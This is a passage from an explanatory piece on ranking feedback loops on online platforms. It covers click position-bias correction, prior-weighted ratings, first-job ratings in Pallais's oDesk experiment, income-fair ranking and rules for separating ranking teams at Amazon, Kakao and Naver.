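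Within three months, about 50% more videos in that group had reached 10,000 later positive responses. The increase was much the same at ten million, so reserving places helped big hits emerge as well as modest ones. The gap also widened over time because creators in that group produced more successful videos. However, these figures only count successful videos, and viewers may not care whether a hit comes from a newcomer.

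### Correcting clicks for position

Position-bias correction leaves the list alone and changes how the platform reads its records. In the model of a ranked list in *Beyond Exposure*, the chance of a click is the chance that a user examines the item multiplied by the chance that it is relevant. Dividing by the first leaves the second. For an item shown to n users, the estimate is

estimated relevance = (1/n) × sum of (click ÷ chance of examination)

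where a click counts as 1 and no click as 0. This is *inverse-propensity weighting*, and the propensity is the chance of examination.

Suppose users always look at the product in first place and look at the one in third place half of the time. Out of 1,000 users, 300 click the first product and 150 click the third. The platform counts each third-place click twice, so it estimates a relevance of 30% for both products. Without this correction, the first product would look twice as good because it was already on top.

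The correction is unreliable for items that users rarely examine. The table gives the standard error of the estimate, assuming 1,000 users and a true relevance of 30%.

| Chance of examination | Expected clicks | Weight of each click | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 300 | 1 | 1.4 points |
| 50% | 150 | 2 | 2.3 points |
| 10% | 30 | 10 | 5.4 points |
| 1% | 3 | 100 | 17 points |

In the last row, a single extra click raises the estimate by ten points. The platform could cap the weight at 10, but the estimate would then average 3% instead of 30%, which would send the item back to the bottom. The platform also has to estimate the chance of examination, and if users actually examine the item 2% of the time, the formula doubles its apparent relevance. If nobody examines an item, it gets no clicks to weight, so the correction can't replace exploration.

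Han and colleagues point out another limit of weighting clicks. It corrects the examples a ranking system learns from, but the system may also use past sales as an input. A new product has no past sales, so a system that has correctly learned that sales matter will still rank it low.

### Pulling thin records towards an average

One bad review can ruin a new product's average. A *prior-weighted rating* changes the scoring step by starting every product with some imaginary ratings, which real ones gradually outweigh. Ma and colleagues use ratings that are either good or bad:

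score = (α + R) / (α + β + n)

Here R is the number of good ratings among n real ones, and α and β are the numbers of imaginary good and bad ratings. The strength of the prior is α + β. The following scores assume that 80% of the imaginary ratings are good.

| Imaginary ratings | After one bad rating | After one good rating | After 95 good ratings out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 95% |
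| 10 | 73% | 82% | 94% |
| 100 | 79% | 80% | 88% |

With a prior worth 100 imaginary ratings, a single rating hardly matters, but an excellent product still looks fairly ordinary after 100 buyers. Ma and colleagues prove that in their method, when all products collect ratings at the same rate, a stronger prior always makes the scores of equally good products more alike but never brings their average score closer to the truth.

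They also simulated a market in which customers favour highly rated products. Compared with no prior, a weak one reduced the differences in how often customers chose equally good products by 30%, but lowered the quality of what customers got by 10%. That looks worthwhile, though the two percentages measure different things. With the strongest prior, customers chose all products about equally often, and their loss compared with always buying the best product available nearly tripled.

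A weak prior leaves much of the loop in place. Among the best quarter of products, those that pleased all of their first four buyers were later chosen more than six times as often as those that pleased only one.

Amazon's assumed rating of 100% was in effect a prior of infinite strength, which no amount of evidence could change. A newer method that Amazon researchers describe may have a similar weakness. In *Behavioral Feature Boosting via Substitute Relationships for E-commerce Search*, Dong, Momma and colleagues (2026) give a new product the average recent sales figure of similar products, using a mean of five per new product. One fountain pen's figure went from 89 to 297, and the pen rose from eighth place to third.

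The method uses the higher of the product's own figure and the borrowed one. A product that sells badly after its promotion therefore keeps the borrowed figure, unless other parts of the ranking correct for this. In a four-week test, unit sales rose by 0.35% for new products and by 0.22% overall. The researchers counted a result as significant if it had at least a 66% probability of being positive, so these gains are small and uncertain. The shop has used the method since 2025.

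### A first job and a public record

Workers without a record can't get the jobs that would give them one. Pallais's hiring experiment on oDesk, a marketplace for remote work, changed the recording step. Pallais hired 952 workers at random from the 3,767 who had applied for a ten-hour data-entry job at $3 an hour or less, and used the rest as a control group. About three quarters of the chosen workers had never had a job on the site.

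Workers who did the job got a public rating from one to five for speed, accuracy and reliability. Half of the chosen workers could also get a detailed comment if they scored at least four. The others got at most a polite sentence.

According to the 2013 working paper, 30% of the novices who received the polite sentence found another job within two months, compared with 12% of the control group. They earned $27 on average, compared with $10 in the control group. Experienced workers gained nothing from one more ordinary review, but the detailed comments raised their average earnings from $101 to $187. For novices, the detailed comments added no clear benefit beyond the ordinary review.

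The rating seems to have caused the novices' gains. In the first week, other employers could see that someone had hired these workers but not how well they had done, and the workers got no more jobs than the control group. The gains began once the ratings appeared. Practice is an unlikely explanation, since the average worker spent only 7.6 hours on the job.

A more informative record helps some workers and hurts others. Among workers with good ratings, a comment revealing that they had met the deadline raised average earnings by $24, while one revealing that they had missed it lowered average earnings by $35.

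#### Did other workers lose?

To check whether the newly hired workers had taken jobs from others, Pallais compared oDesk's 74 job categories before and after the experiment. Employment rose and wages fell in the categories that received more of the newly rated workers, relative to the rest. Pallais estimates that the chosen workers did 1,010 extra hours a week and that total hours on the site rose by 950, so they displaced little other work.

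This evidence is weaker than the comparison of individual workers, because nobody assigned the categories at random. The 60-hour difference also comes from two uncertain estimates. Other workers could earn less because of lower wages, even if they kept their hours.

#### Who should pay for the first job

Hiring each worker cost Pallais $16.64 on average, and after six months the average worker had earned about $66 more than the average worker in the control group. But an ordinary employer who hires a novice pays the cost, while the worker and later employers get most of the benefit.

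Novices can offer a discount. Ahmed, Tirmazee and Wu (2025), in *Beliefs, Reputation, and Barriers to Entry in Online Labor Markets*, sent 2,812 applications to 703 data-entry jobs from profiles with and without a work history. Novices who asked for the full budget heard back from 3.4% of employers. Asking for 20% less raised this to about 5.3%, the same rate as for experienced workers at full price. Only 17% of real novices bid below the budget, partly because they feared that employers would take a low bid as a sign of poor quality. When a job invitation stated that the employer would not judge them by their bid, the share of novices who bid low rose from 5.5% to 20.5%. If all novices offered a discount, it would help each of them less.

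The platform can also subsidize the hiring of workers who have no reviews. Cui estimates that a worker receives only 35% of the value of a typical first review, and future employers receive the rest, so workers invest too little in getting one. In Cui's model of Freelancer.com, a 30% subsidy would raise the total benefit to workers, employers and the platform by 22%. The platform would prefer a 20% subsidy, because it pays the full cost and recovers only its commission. The smaller subsidy would still achieve 80% of the possible gain.

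### Balancing income instead of exposure

Items with equal exposure can still earn very different amounts. If two equally good restaurants each get 1,000 views, one at noon when 5% of viewers order and the other at 3 p.m. when 1% do, the first gets 50 orders and the second gets 10. *Beyond Exposure* proposes a ranking method, DIDRF, that aims to make each item's total income proportional to its relevance. It fills the list from the top, adding each item's relevance to a correction for its past income and picking the item with the highest total for each place. The correction moves up items that have earned too little for their relevance.

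The table compares the method, at its fairest setting, with ranking by relevance alone.

| Search data and source of income patterns | Relevance | Reduction in income unfairness | Loss of ranking quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 784 queries, advertising | Known | 95% | 12% |
| 784 queries, advertising | Estimated from clicks | 89% | 10% |
| 31,531 queries, online shop | Known | 67% | 11% |
| 31,531 queries, online shop | Estimated from clicks | 53% | 12% |

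The improvement over the fairest competing method in each test was much smaller, between 6% and 11%. The incomes are also artificial. The researchers took patterns over time from real adverts and products, attached them to unrelated search results, and assumed that the platform already knew how much each view was worth.

On a real platform, this method would create a damping loop, since high past income lowers an item's rank. That could offset an old advantage, but it could also reward sellers who earn little per view because they charge too much, unless the measure of relevance accounts for price. Sellers would have a reason to hide income by completing sales elsewhere. The damping could also distort tests on sellers, as pacing does in advertising.

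Few studies check whether such corrections keep working after repeated retraining. Of the 347 papers Stoecker and colleagues found in a search, 24 tested a remedy over repeated updates, in simulations or with live users. More than half of those 24 measured only performance, such as clicks, so their results don't show whether the remedy made outcomes fairer.

### Rules for measuring sellers and changing scores

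A platform can explore a lot and still favour its own business. The disputes at Amazon, Kakao and Naver suggest rules that could prevent this, but they don't show how well those rules work.

The most direct rule is to measure all sellers under the same conditions, as Amazon's commitments in the EU partly require. For Kakao, this would mean counting a refusal only when a driver was free and had time to answer. Such a rule takes little extra work where the platform already has the data, as Amazon had for its own late parcels. Kakao has data on when a driver is carrying one of its own passengers, but not on when the driver is carrying a passenger from another app.

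But equal treatment can remove a useful signal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 97% of parcels arrive on time when the platform delivers them and 93% when sellers use their own couriers. If the platform ignores this difference, buyers who choose a new seller with its own courier get four more late parcels per hundred than buyers who choose one using the platform's service.

The platform can keep the signal and let each seller's results override it. For example, it could give each new seller a prior worth 100 orders, set at the measured average for the seller's delivery method. A seller with its own courier starts at 93%. After 1,000 orders, 99% of them on time, its score is (93 + 990) / 1,100, or 98.5%, which is above the average for the platform's own service. However, good newcomers can start behind because of other sellers' late parcels, and they may need exploration to catch up.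 The method also requires fair records for both groups, or the prior will carry over an old bias.

#### Keeping a record of changes

A platform could record every change to a score with its date, its purpose and a forecast of who would gain, and could reverse a change whose effects differed from the forecast. Naver's simulation of its same-mall rule shows that such forecasts are feasible. A complete record would also have helped settle whether the commission had picked five unrepresentative changes out of 50.

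Publishing all the details would help sellers manipulate the ranking, so some of the record might have to go only to an auditor or a regulator. Disclosure to shoppers is a poor substitute, because labels in the Korean test shop increased sales of the favoured product. Staff who must write down their reasons may also learn to write down only acceptable ones. The forecast is harder to misrepresent, because an auditor can rerun it.

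#### Separating the ranking team

A separate ranking team could refuse requests like the one from the executive in charge of Naver Pay. It could also deny the company's own departments the kind of early access to a new ranking system that Naver's video department had.

Separation shuts out the people who run deliveries or payments, who often know things that would improve the ranking. It also leaves the company's incentives in place, since both teams ultimately answer to the same management. A system that learns to maximise the company's profit could favour the company's own products even if nobody asks it to. So the separation has to cover the choice of what the system maximises, as well as contact between the teams.
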